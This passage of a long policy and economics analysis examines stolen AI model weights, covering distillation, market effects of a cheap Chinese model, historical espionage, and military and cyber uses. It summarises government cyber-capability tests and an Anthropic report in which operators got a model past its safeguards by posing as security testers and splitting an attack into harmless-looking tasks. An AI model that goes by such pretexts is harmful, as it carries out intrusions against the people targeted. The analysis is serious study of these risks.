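The higher rate also lasts only while the stolen model is better at research than anything else the thief could use. In the story, OpenBrain has Agent-3 a month after the theft. A thief still using Agent-2 would then start falling behind again, by one month of ordinary research each month, though it would keep what it had already discovered.

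### What the file lacks

Weights do not come with the software that runs them efficiently. How that software divides the model among chips, groups requests and stores what each agent has read affects u in the formula. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's own tool served a DeepSeek model on Nvidia B200s at three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a free serving program. doubleAI is promoting that tool, so its figure may be near the best case. The result still shows that two owners of the same chips and weights can run very different numbers of copies.

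A thief could start from vLLM or similar software for running models, but would have to adapt it if the stolen model had an unpublished design. Good software matters more on older chips. In Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, each token cost about a tenth as much on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, as on the previous generation, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and by mid-2026 a group led by the country's top developer uses almost half of it. The developer still has to scramble to get the stolen model, Agent-2, running efficiently.

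The thief also gets no support from the owner's engineers, who know the model's faults and how to work around them, and who keep improving it. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so the stolen version is out of date within a day. The programs that let a model use tools and work with files are separate from the weights, as Anthropic's accidental release of the Claude Code source showed. A thief who did not take them would have to write its own.

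A capable thief can make up for some of this by retraining the model or distilling it into a smaller one. The thief could distill it without limits or fees, using the full probabilities that commercial services withhold. The smaller model would have a lower N and run on fewer chips, though it would lose some ability. For a thief with a few hundred chips, distillation may be the most practical use of the stolen file.

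Building a successor is much harder. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about the data, practice tasks and failed experiments behind it. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on large amounts of filtered synthetic data, billions of dollars' worth of recordings of people doing long tasks, and an expanding set of practice tasks. The stolen file contains none of these. The thief could have the model generate new training data and help design experiments, but would still have to rediscover much of what the owner already knows.

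For this reason, a thief who takes both the weights and the methods gains far more than one who takes only the weights. The spies in *AI 2027* collect OpenBrain's secrets for years before they take the weights. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a model able to replace the best human researchers, and perhaps the weights as well. Russian spies in *AI 2027* also routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but they gain little because Russia has no notable AI project.

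## Working out who gains and loses economically

A thief may gain less from a stolen model than its owner loses, and customers who had no part in the theft may gain more than either. The size of these gains and losses depends on whether the stolen copy reaches the market, how many customers its seller can serve, and how soon a better model replaces it.

### How the route changes the outcome

A model's abilities can spread through theft of the weights, distillation, open release or sale, and each route treats the parties differently.

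| Party | Theft of weights | Distillation | Open release by the owner | Sale or licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Loses exclusive use and gets nothing | May collect usage fees, but loses some of its lead | Gives up charging for the model itself | Gets a price and chooses the buyer |
| Copier or buyer | Gets the whole model, but has reason to hide it | Gets part of the ability and can sell the result under its own name | Gets only what everyone else gets | Gets the model, with conditions |
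| Customers | Gain only if the thief sells to them | Get a cheaper, usually weaker alternative | Can choose between hosts or run it themselves | Gain if the buyer serves them better or more cheaply |
| Other developers | Face a stronger competitor | Face lower prices | Face lower prices, but can build on the model | Face a stronger competitor |
| Owner's state | Loses leverage, perhaps without knowing it | Loses leverage, but its businesses may get cheaper AI | Gives up control over access, but may gain influence | Can sometimes attach conditions |
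| Copier's state | Gains a capability that it can use in secret | Gains a more competitive industry | Gains no more than other states | Gains access that the seller's state may cut off |
| Third countries | See little change unless the thief sells or publishes | Gain a second supplier | Can run the model on their own chips | Depend on the seller's terms |

A thief can also publish the stolen model weights. Customers and third countries then benefit much as they would from an open release, but the owner has not consented to it.

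Theft of weights probably affects prices less often than distillation does. If a thief sells access to a stolen model, the owner and investigators can query it for signs of its origin. The thief can hide the theft by using the model only in-house, but then prices for customers don't change. A distilled model is a new model, so its developer can advertise it openly and compete on price.

### Cheaper AI now, less money for the next model

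Copying an existing model usually makes AI cheaper and lets more people use it, but it also reduces what a developer can expect to earn from the next model.

Suppose a developer spends $8 billion to create a model that sells for one year before a better one replaces it. Each unit of use, say a million tokens, costs $2 to serve. At a price of P dollars, customers buy

billions of units = 2.2 − 0.1 × P

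With no competitor, the developer earns most by charging $12. It sells 1 billion units and keeps $10 on each, so it has $2 billion left after paying for the research. Many customers would have paid more than $12, and the extra they would have paid adds up to $5 billion, which is the users' gain in the table.

| Who sells the model | Price | Units sold | Owner keeps | Copier keeps | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
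| The owner alone | $12 | 1.00 billion | $10.0 billion | – | $5.0 billion |
| The owner and a copier with few chips | $11.50 | 1.05 billion | $9.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.5 billion |
| The owner and a copier with plenty of chips | $4 | 1.80 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Anyone, after the copier publishes the weights | $2 | 2.00 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $20.0 billion |

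The copier with few chips can supply only 0.1 billion units, and the owner charges the remaining customers the most profitable price. The $4 price is an assumption about how hard two well-supplied sellers would compete, and they split the sales equally.

Once the model exists, a well-supplied copier raises the combined gain of users and sellers by $4.8 billion, from $15 billion to $19.8 billion. But a developer that expected this from the start would not spend $8 billion on research to earn $1.8 billion. Each later model that the fear of copying prevents would cost the world $7 billion, which is the $15 billion gain without copying minus the $8 billion spent on research.

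Copying does not have to be certain to have this effect. If q is the chance that a well-supplied copier appears on the first day, the developer breaks even when

10 − 8.2 × q = 8

This gives a q of about 24 percent. If copying is certain but takes time, the developer needs about nine months alone in the market to recover its costs.

That result is too pessimistic for the real industry. In the example, a full copy after four months, roughly the recent lag of open-weight models, would leave the owner with $4.5 billion, far too little to pay for the research. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its spending on compute. Models that trail the leader are evidently weaker substitutes than a perfect copy, and demand has grown fast enough to support several sellers.

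The underlying worry is still reasonable. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that American developers can recover their training costs only if their best capabilities stay largely proprietary. On this view, a Chinese developer that distils those capabilities and publishes the result subsidises the world's AI users at the American developers' expense.

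Some economists doubt that exclusive rights are needed to pay for innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (2011), a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found no evidence that patents and copyright foster innovation overall. The finding may not extend to frontier models, which, unlike most inventions, require billions of dollars before the first sale.

The example also shows why a developer would rarely license its weights to a direct competitor. The competitor would earn $1.8 billion, which is too little to cover the owner's $8.2 billion loss. A licence makes more sense when the buyer can reach customers that the owner cannot.

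### When the owner loses little

A copy does little damage if it comes late. In the example, a copier with plenty of chips that appears one month before the next model costs the owner about $0.7 billion, less than a tenth of its earnings. A copier with few chips does similarly little damage even if it appears on the first day, because it soon runs out of capacity and most customers have to stay with the owner. But if that copier publishes the weights, its shortage of chips no longer protects the owner, because any company with spare chips can serve the model.

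The owner also loses few current sales if the copier serves customers the owner could not have reached. Lohn (2026) points out in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, that both the leading American developers and China's internet controls block the developers' services in China. A stolen Claude that served only Chinese users would therefore take little revenue from Anthropic, though its new owner could still use it to help build a product to sell elsewhere.

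Existing customers may also find it expensive to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors ahead of Anthropic's share sale, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. It puts Claude Code's annual revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of the corporate market for AI coding at 54 percent. Companies have built the tool into the systems they use to test and release software, so they can't replace it just by choosing another model. The note also warns that Anthropic depends heavily on this one market.

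Statistics from other industries suggest that the losses can be severe. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets from American firms, about four-fifths of them for China's benefit. Revenue and research spending at listed firms that lost secrets fell by roughly 40 percent within five years, relative to others in the same industry.

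Firms that kept their secrets despite an attempted theft did not decline, as they should have if thieves had simply picked firms that were about to decline. This evidence is convincing for revenue but weaker for research spending, where Kao and Tadepalli could not statistically separate the effects of successful and failed attempts.

Two of their results suggest that a frontier AI developer would lose less than the average victim. Revenue losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research, probably because stolen technology stays valuable for longer there, and frontier AI changes fast. Research spending fell only in industries with many competitors, and frontier AI has few leading firms. Victims in concentrated industries seem to have kept enough profit to keep funding research. However, a model's weights are most of what an AI developer sells, while a stolen paint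 formula may be one of a company's many products. The sample also contains only detected and disclosed thefts, which may be unusually damaging.

The thief's country did not clearly gain what the victims lost. US exports in the affected sectors fell by 60 percent over ten years, but Chinese exports fell at first and then only recovered. This result is less certain than the one for revenue, because Chinese exports rose in sectors where the theft had failed, which suggests that other differences between the sectors also affected exports.

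### What East Germany gained from spying

Researchers can rarely see what a thief did with stolen secrets. East Germany is an exception, because part of its spies' database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how much East Germany gained from stolen West German technology between 1970 and 1989.

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. Each entry had a date, a source and keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". In a 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign the entries to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of the entries concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

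They then calculated each sector's productivity in both countries, meaning the output that the amount of labour and capital could not explain. For each sector, they compared the information that arrived over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the next three:

change in gap = a × (pieces of information ÷ output) + b × (gap in patents) + c × (starting gap) + sector and year effects

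Patents are a proxy for each country's own research. The sector effects remove steady differences between sectors, and the year effects remove shocks that hit all sectors at once. In the working paper, a is −0.049 when output is in millions of euros. An increase of typical size in the flow of information, 1.4 pieces per million euros of output, therefore narrowed the gap by about 7 percent.

The Stasi might have spied hardest in sectors where West Germany was about to pull ahead, which would hide part of the benefit to East Germany. To test for this, Glitz and Meyersson used only the variation in stolen information that came from informants already in place in 1970, and then the variation that arose when productive informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave larger effects than the main method. Glitz and Meyersson also found no general link between the stolen information and West Germany's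 productivity gap with 18 other developed countries that did not receive it.

"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates in its published version that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's figures imply only about 6 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

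Stasi espionage slowed the growth of West Germany's productivity lead in computers and electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, but did not close the gap. West German productivity in that sector was 376 percent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. The working paper estimates that the 1989 figure would have been 562 percent without espionage.

East Germany's own research also seems to have suffered. A typical increase in stolen information was followed by a fall in patent applications equal to about half the East German average, while West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since a firm that copies an invention has less to patent. But the result fits historians' accounts of a country that put more and more effort into stealing technology and less into developing it. After reunification in 1990, East German firms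 lost their secret sources and had to compete with Western firms that had decades of research experience.

### What carries over to AI

The East German spies helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German level. In the working paper, a given amount of information had about 12 times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps as in the quarter with the largest. The effect in the quarter with the largest gaps was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Engineers have to understand a stolen design before they can use it. Likewise, a developer with good staff and a nearly competitive model can do far more with a rival's training method than a developer that is years behind.

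The amount of information the Stasi gathered was a poor guide to its value. Most of the measurable benefit came from the fewer than 3 percent of assessed pieces that the Stasi rated "very valuable". Investigators should therefore be wary of ranking AI thefts by terabytes or millions of exchanges, because one successful training method could be worth more than a large archive of ordinary model answers.

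The harm to a copier's own research may also carry over to AI, though nobody has measured it there. A laboratory that relies on Claude's answers may never learn to produce equally good training data itself, so it would struggle if Anthropic cut off its access. But Chinese developers publish a good deal of original research, so any such effect has not stopped them from innovating.

East German espionage is a poor guide to how AI theft would affect its victims. It had no measurable effect on West German productivity, largely because firms in the two countries sold in separate markets. Chinese AI developers, by contrast, sell to the same companies in Europe, Asia and the United States as their American competitors. They could also use what they stole sooner. A developer with enough chips could put a stolen model to work within weeks, while East German factories needed years to turn a blueprint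 into a product.

Spying was also very cheap. Glitz and Meyersson put its benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark, while the whole foreign intelligence service had a yearly operating budget of 17.5 million East German Mark and 13.5 million Deutsche Mark. The budget excludes what factories spent to use the information, and Glitz and Meyersson advise caution with the figures. Even if the true cost were 50 times as high, a government would have had a strong reason to continue.

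### Prices and shares after Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests how a cheap follower affects the market. Moonshot's own engineering certainly contributed to the model, and how much distillation contributed is unknown, so K3's total effect is an upper limit on the effect of any copying behind it.

The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026) that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, 70 percent less than the $50 Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5. Customers care about the total price of a finished task, so K3 would lose this advantage on any task where it needed more than 3.3 times as many output tokens as Fable.

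Customers can also divide their work between rival developers. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones. Anthropic keeps the most valuable work in such an arrangement but loses some of the volume. In June, before Moonshot released K3, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were having second thoughts about their AI spending and investigating cheaper models.

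Other Chinese developers may have been hit hardest. Shares in Z.ai fell 28.5 percent on the day of K3's release and another 19.6 percent on the next trading day, according to *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. The two falls cut the company's market value by about 42 percent. MiniMax lost 15.6 percent on the first day. Both firms sell inexpensive models, so K3 competed with them more directly than with Anthropic.

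The American developers' losses are harder to measure because the companies were not yet listed on the stock market. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, as saying that $314 billion had disappeared from IG's valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such estimates reflect investors' mood over a few days, and neither company had lost that much in sales.

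Shares in chip companies also fell, because investors feared that cheap models would reduce the need for expensive computing. An index of semiconductor shares lost about 10 percent in a week, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC dropped 7 percent despite a large rise in its quarterly operating profit. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4 percent on hopes that more competition between AI developers would increase their spending on infrastructure.

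The fear about chips may have been misplaced. *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* (Lango, 2026), published on an investment site, noted that K3 itself soon ran into a chip shortage. If a lower price attracts enough new use, total spending on computing rises even though each answer costs less. In the worked example, cutting the price from $12 to $4 raises use by 80 percent. American technology shares had also fallen sharply after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, then recovered once OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments of many billions of dollars.

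Developers can also respond to copying by working harder. Kao and Tadepalli found that in sectors where one firm had lost secrets, other firms were about 5 percent more likely to file a patent and employed slightly more scientists. A cheap competitor may have a similar effect in AI as long as the leaders can raise money. Investment could fall later if investors conclude that no developer can stay ahead long enough to repay them.

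### Leverage for the two states

The United States gains from its AI companies because they pay taxes and wages at home, and because foreign dependence on their models gives Washington influence. Lohn argues that cheap Chinese models threaten both the American companies' market and that influence. He says American companies are racing to build the most capable system, ideally one that can improve itself, at almost any cost, while Chinese developers aim to reach as many users as possible with models that are good enough and often free.

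Some evidence suggests that this approach is working. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of tokens in late 2024 and about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most companies.

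Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If all the Chinese models on OpenRouter charged K3's price and all the others charged Fable's, their 61 percent of tokens would account for only about 32 percent of spending. That is consistent with the much smaller revenues Chinese AI firms have earned so far.

Washington has also weakened its own position. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, showed foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Better security against theft would not restore those customers' trust. An assessor who blames copying for all of America's lost influence would therefore overestimate how much of it a crackdown on copying could recover.

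Some of the gains from Chinese models go to Americans. Lohn notes that large US companies use these models partly because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an American developer. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with these models, accepted in a July 2026 company statement that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. A cheaper model can therefore reduce an American developer's profits while raising US economic output.

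China gains exports, influence and more productive businesses. The government gains less when a developer publishes its model, because other countries can use the model too. The government also has to consider how much Chinese developers depend on American models, because those developers would gain less from distillation if American companies managed to block it.

### Is it better to be first or to adopt widely?

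The effect of these gains and losses on national power depends on where a country's economic strength comes from. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that broad adoption matters more than being first. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. Countries benefit most when they train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect researchers with businesses.

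Ding contrasts this with the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its profits. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread new manufacturing methods more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, which was better at using computers across its economy.

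A simple formula captures the idea:

national gain = share of the economy that uses AI × productivity gain where it is used

If the best model raises productivity by 10 percent in a fifth of one country's economy, the national gain is 2 percent. If a weaker model raises productivity by 7 percent in two-fifths of another country's economy, that country gains 2.8 percent. Without wider adoption, the first country would need a model that raises productivity by 14 percent to catch up.

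Under Ding's theory, stealing one model would shift little economic power between the United States and China. Chinese businesses can already download models only a few months behind the best, and their main difficulty is putting them to use. Releasing a model for free could matter more than stealing one, because it removes a cost for every business that wants to adopt AI.

The strongest objection is that AI, unlike electricity, already helps to build better versions of itself. A follower without that help falls further behind each month. If that continued, the leader's models might become so much better that modest adoption at home would outweigh wide adoption of weaker models elsewhere. AI agents might also do much of the work of fitting AI into businesses, cutting the time adoption takes from decades to years.

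Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that one country could keep such a windfall, because competition and open-source models spread the gains. That has been true of AI so far, but the argument is weaker for a future model that its developer keeps for its own research. Outsiders can't distil or download a model they can't reach, so they would have to steal it. If this objection is right, theft matters most in this case, and watching the market for released models would give little warning of it.

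The disagreement is partly about timescales. Over the next year or two, a faster research programme could change which country has the best models. A broad rise in national productivity would still need power stations, trained staff and managers willing to change how their firms work, and stolen weights provide none of these.

### Third countries and the second supplier

Most countries cannot build a frontier model, so they clearly gain from having a second supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. The cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A government with only one supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and political conditions. Having the option of a cheaper model that is nearly as good lets it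 bargain, even if it never switches.

Open weights offer more protection than a second online service, because nobody can withdraw a file that a country has already downloaded. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national model and K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. So does a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June 2026. Their developers can adapt Qwen to local needs without paying for the original training.

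Countries without suitable computers benefit less. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the graphics processors commonly used for AI. The others can run small versions of open-weight models on ordinary servers, but have to send their data abroad to use larger ones.

A Chinese supplier also brings risks. Lohn cites a security company's finding that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibetans or Uighurs. A government can test a downloaded model for such faults, though it may not find them all. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Some US officials have considered barring American businesses from using Chinese models, and a country that built its public services on one could come under pressure to replace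 it.

A third country gains from a cheap copy whether or not the original developer recovers its costs, and it contributes little to them. But it also has an interest in the next model being funded. If copying eventually slowed investment in frontier models, the follower would have less to copy, and both of the country's suppliers would improve more slowly.

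## Estimating the military effect

A stolen model could affect the military balance long before it affects a country's productivity, because an army or intelligence service may need it for only a few tasks. But carrying out a successful operation against a real opponent takes much more than having the model's weights.

### From a stolen file to military power

| What the thief needs | What it involves | How it can fail |
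|---|---|---|
| A task the model does well | Clearly better results than the thief's other models give | A free model is already good enough, or no model does the task reliably |
| Enough compute | Chips to run the copies for as long as the operation lasts | The chips are too few, too old or busy with other work |
| Integration into forces | Links to sensors, networks and weapons, and staff who know when to trust the output | The work takes longer than the model's lead lasts |
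| An opponent who has not adapted | Weaknesses that are still open when the attack comes | The opponent repairs them, changes its procedures or defends itself with a similar model |

A failure at any of these steps can cancel the whole gain. Most military uses would probably stall at integration, because the stolen model ages while engineers work on it:

months of advantage = length of the lead − months needed to integrate the model

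With a five-month lead, a hacking team that needs one month to start using the model gets four months of advantage. An air force that needs two years to build the model into its drones gets none, because by then its opponent could have downloaded a better one.

Civilian evidence suggests that China may be slow at this step. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that China is much worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, and that its businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and key industrial software. Armed forces may do better than businesses, since a government can order a unit to use a tool.

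The opponent has an unusual advantage if its own country built the stolen model, because defenders there can use the same model to search their networks for flaws. They are limited mainly by how quickly they can repair those flaws. Lohn points out that operators cannot easily shut down some systems to update them, and that updates occasionally crash computers. Attackers can also study a published repair to work out the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. An opponent that discovered the theft might also respond with force.

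### What the Kimi K3 tests measured

Cyber operations are the best-measured military use of AI, because researchers can build a target network and record how far a model gets into it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

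ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

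The table includes GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests before K3. The US average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
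| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with those models. They are closer to what a thief could do, because filters that check requests run on the developer's servers and do not come with the weights. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

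The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders, the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access. The test is much weaker evidence that K3 could do the same to a defence ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

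### What a stolen US model would have added

On the network test, repeated attempts could make up much of the difference. K3 succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, and the two best US models in about 65 percent. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, K3 would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Cost would not stop an attacker from making ten attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts a 100-million-token attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Detection is the greater obstacle, since every attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. Let s be the chance that an undetected attempt succeeds and d the chance that the defenders detect an attempt and end the operation. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with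 probability

(1 − d) × s ÷ [d + (1 − d) × s]

If defenders detect one attempt in five, an attacker using K3 succeeds 29 percent of the time, while an attacker using a stolen US model succeeds 72 percent of the time. If defenders never detect an attempt, both attackers eventually succeed. The stolen model therefore helps most against monitored targets, which include most of those that matter in a war.

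Repeated attempts may not help with exploits. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of 41 tasks, while the US models did in about half. K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, but for practical purposes a thief who stole a US model would have gained a new ability.

The ability would not have remained exclusive for long. AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance.

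AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so someone who stole Mythos 5 in June would have had about five months before anyone could download a model of similar ability.

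Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to hack, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The published model still performed as well as the leading models had in June. A government that relies on Chinese developers to hold back such abilities would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

### Attackers who do not need to steal

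An attacker can also rent a model instead of stealing one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation discovered in September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing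 the findings and approving the attack.

Claude also made the operation less efficient, because the operators had to check its results. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of the discoveries it labelled secret were public information. A stolen copy of the same model would have made the same kinds of errors.

The group's main disadvantage was that it could not keep its activity secret from its supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, and over ten days it banned the accounts, warned victims and passed information to the authorities. With its own copy of the weights, the group could have run the model without deceiving a supplier or risking a ban.

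Open-weight models offer the same privacy without theft. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double their volume of attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models. More attacks alone may not achieve much, since Taiwan's government networks already faced 2.6 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025.

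Lee also describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. The Israeli company that investigated could not identify the model. A thief with only 38 chips could run eight agents, according to the earlier calculation, so a small operation of this kind needs very little compute.

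### What only theft provides

A thief can learn what an unreleased model can do. In April 2026, when Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal the model to learn its abilities. A rival that knew them could repair the systems most at risk and stop worrying about abilities the model lacked. It could also test its hacking tools against the model to see which ones a defender using the model would catch. Much of this advantage disappears once the developer releases the model, because the rival can then test it as a customer.

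The developer's list of unpatched flaws may be an even better target. Lohn says that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had not released its full list because the volume was overwhelming. Someone who stole such a list could start attacking without the chips needed to run the model. The list would also be much smaller than a file of weights, so limiting how fast data can leave the network would do little to protect it.

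A stolen list of software flaws loses value as the flaws are fixed. If software makers and users fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws every month, about half would still be open after six months (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This rate is only illustrative, but it shows why a stolen list can remain dangerous after better models have overtaken the one that found the flaws.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had given it secrets from the American programme. The historian David Holloway believes the espionage cut "months or even years" from the Soviet effort, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Popular histories give higher and more precise figures. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* says historians believe espionage saved one to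 two years, and *Soviet Atomic Spies* says it saved two to three years or more. A reasonable range is several months to about three years.

Igor Kurchatov, scientific leader of the Soviet atomic bomb programme, wrote that the intelligence had let his team skip many laborious stages of research. But to make plutonium, the Soviet Union still needed an industry that could obtain uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

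American forecasters misjudged Soviet industry. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, estimated in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb, including three to develop the scientific knowledge. It needed about four. Even if espionage saved three years, that would explain only half of his six-year error. Groves gave three different ranges within three months, so his figure deserves little weight. But analysts could similarly misjudge a rival's AI industry if they credit theft with progress that the rival's own engineers made.

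Stolen training methods are like the stolen bomb secrets, because the thief still needs chips to train a model. Stolen weights are more like stolen plutonium, because they are the product of training, the industrial stage of making a model, and the thief needs chips only to run them.

### Do weights escape the limits on copying weapons?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are hard to copy even with stolen designs. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Copying a modern weapon requires specialised factories, laboratories and test sites, as well as tacit knowledge, which engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down.

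"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts to copy a rival's weapons. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had little more than a decade's experience of building modern warships. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far better access to foreign technology than Germany had had, much of it through espionage. Twenty years later, its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22.

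Stolen secrets can also be useless without the right tools. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge. The US Navy spent ten years and more than $90 million learning to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experts had left.

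Most of this argument does not apply to model weights if the thief only wants to run the model. A copy of the weights is identical to the original and, unlike a stolen design, is already a finished product. The thief can use it without knowing why any weight has a particular value. The thief still needs suitable chips and software, but these are ordinary commercial products, unlike the machine tools needed to make a submarine propeller.

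The same argument applies when the thief puts the model into a weapon. The American F-35 fighter depends on 5.6 million lines of code, and Gilli and Gilli report that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons. A stolen model would be one more component to connect to the thief's own sensors and radios and test in realistic conditions. Gilli and Gilli also argue that civilian engineering skills transfer poorly to such work.

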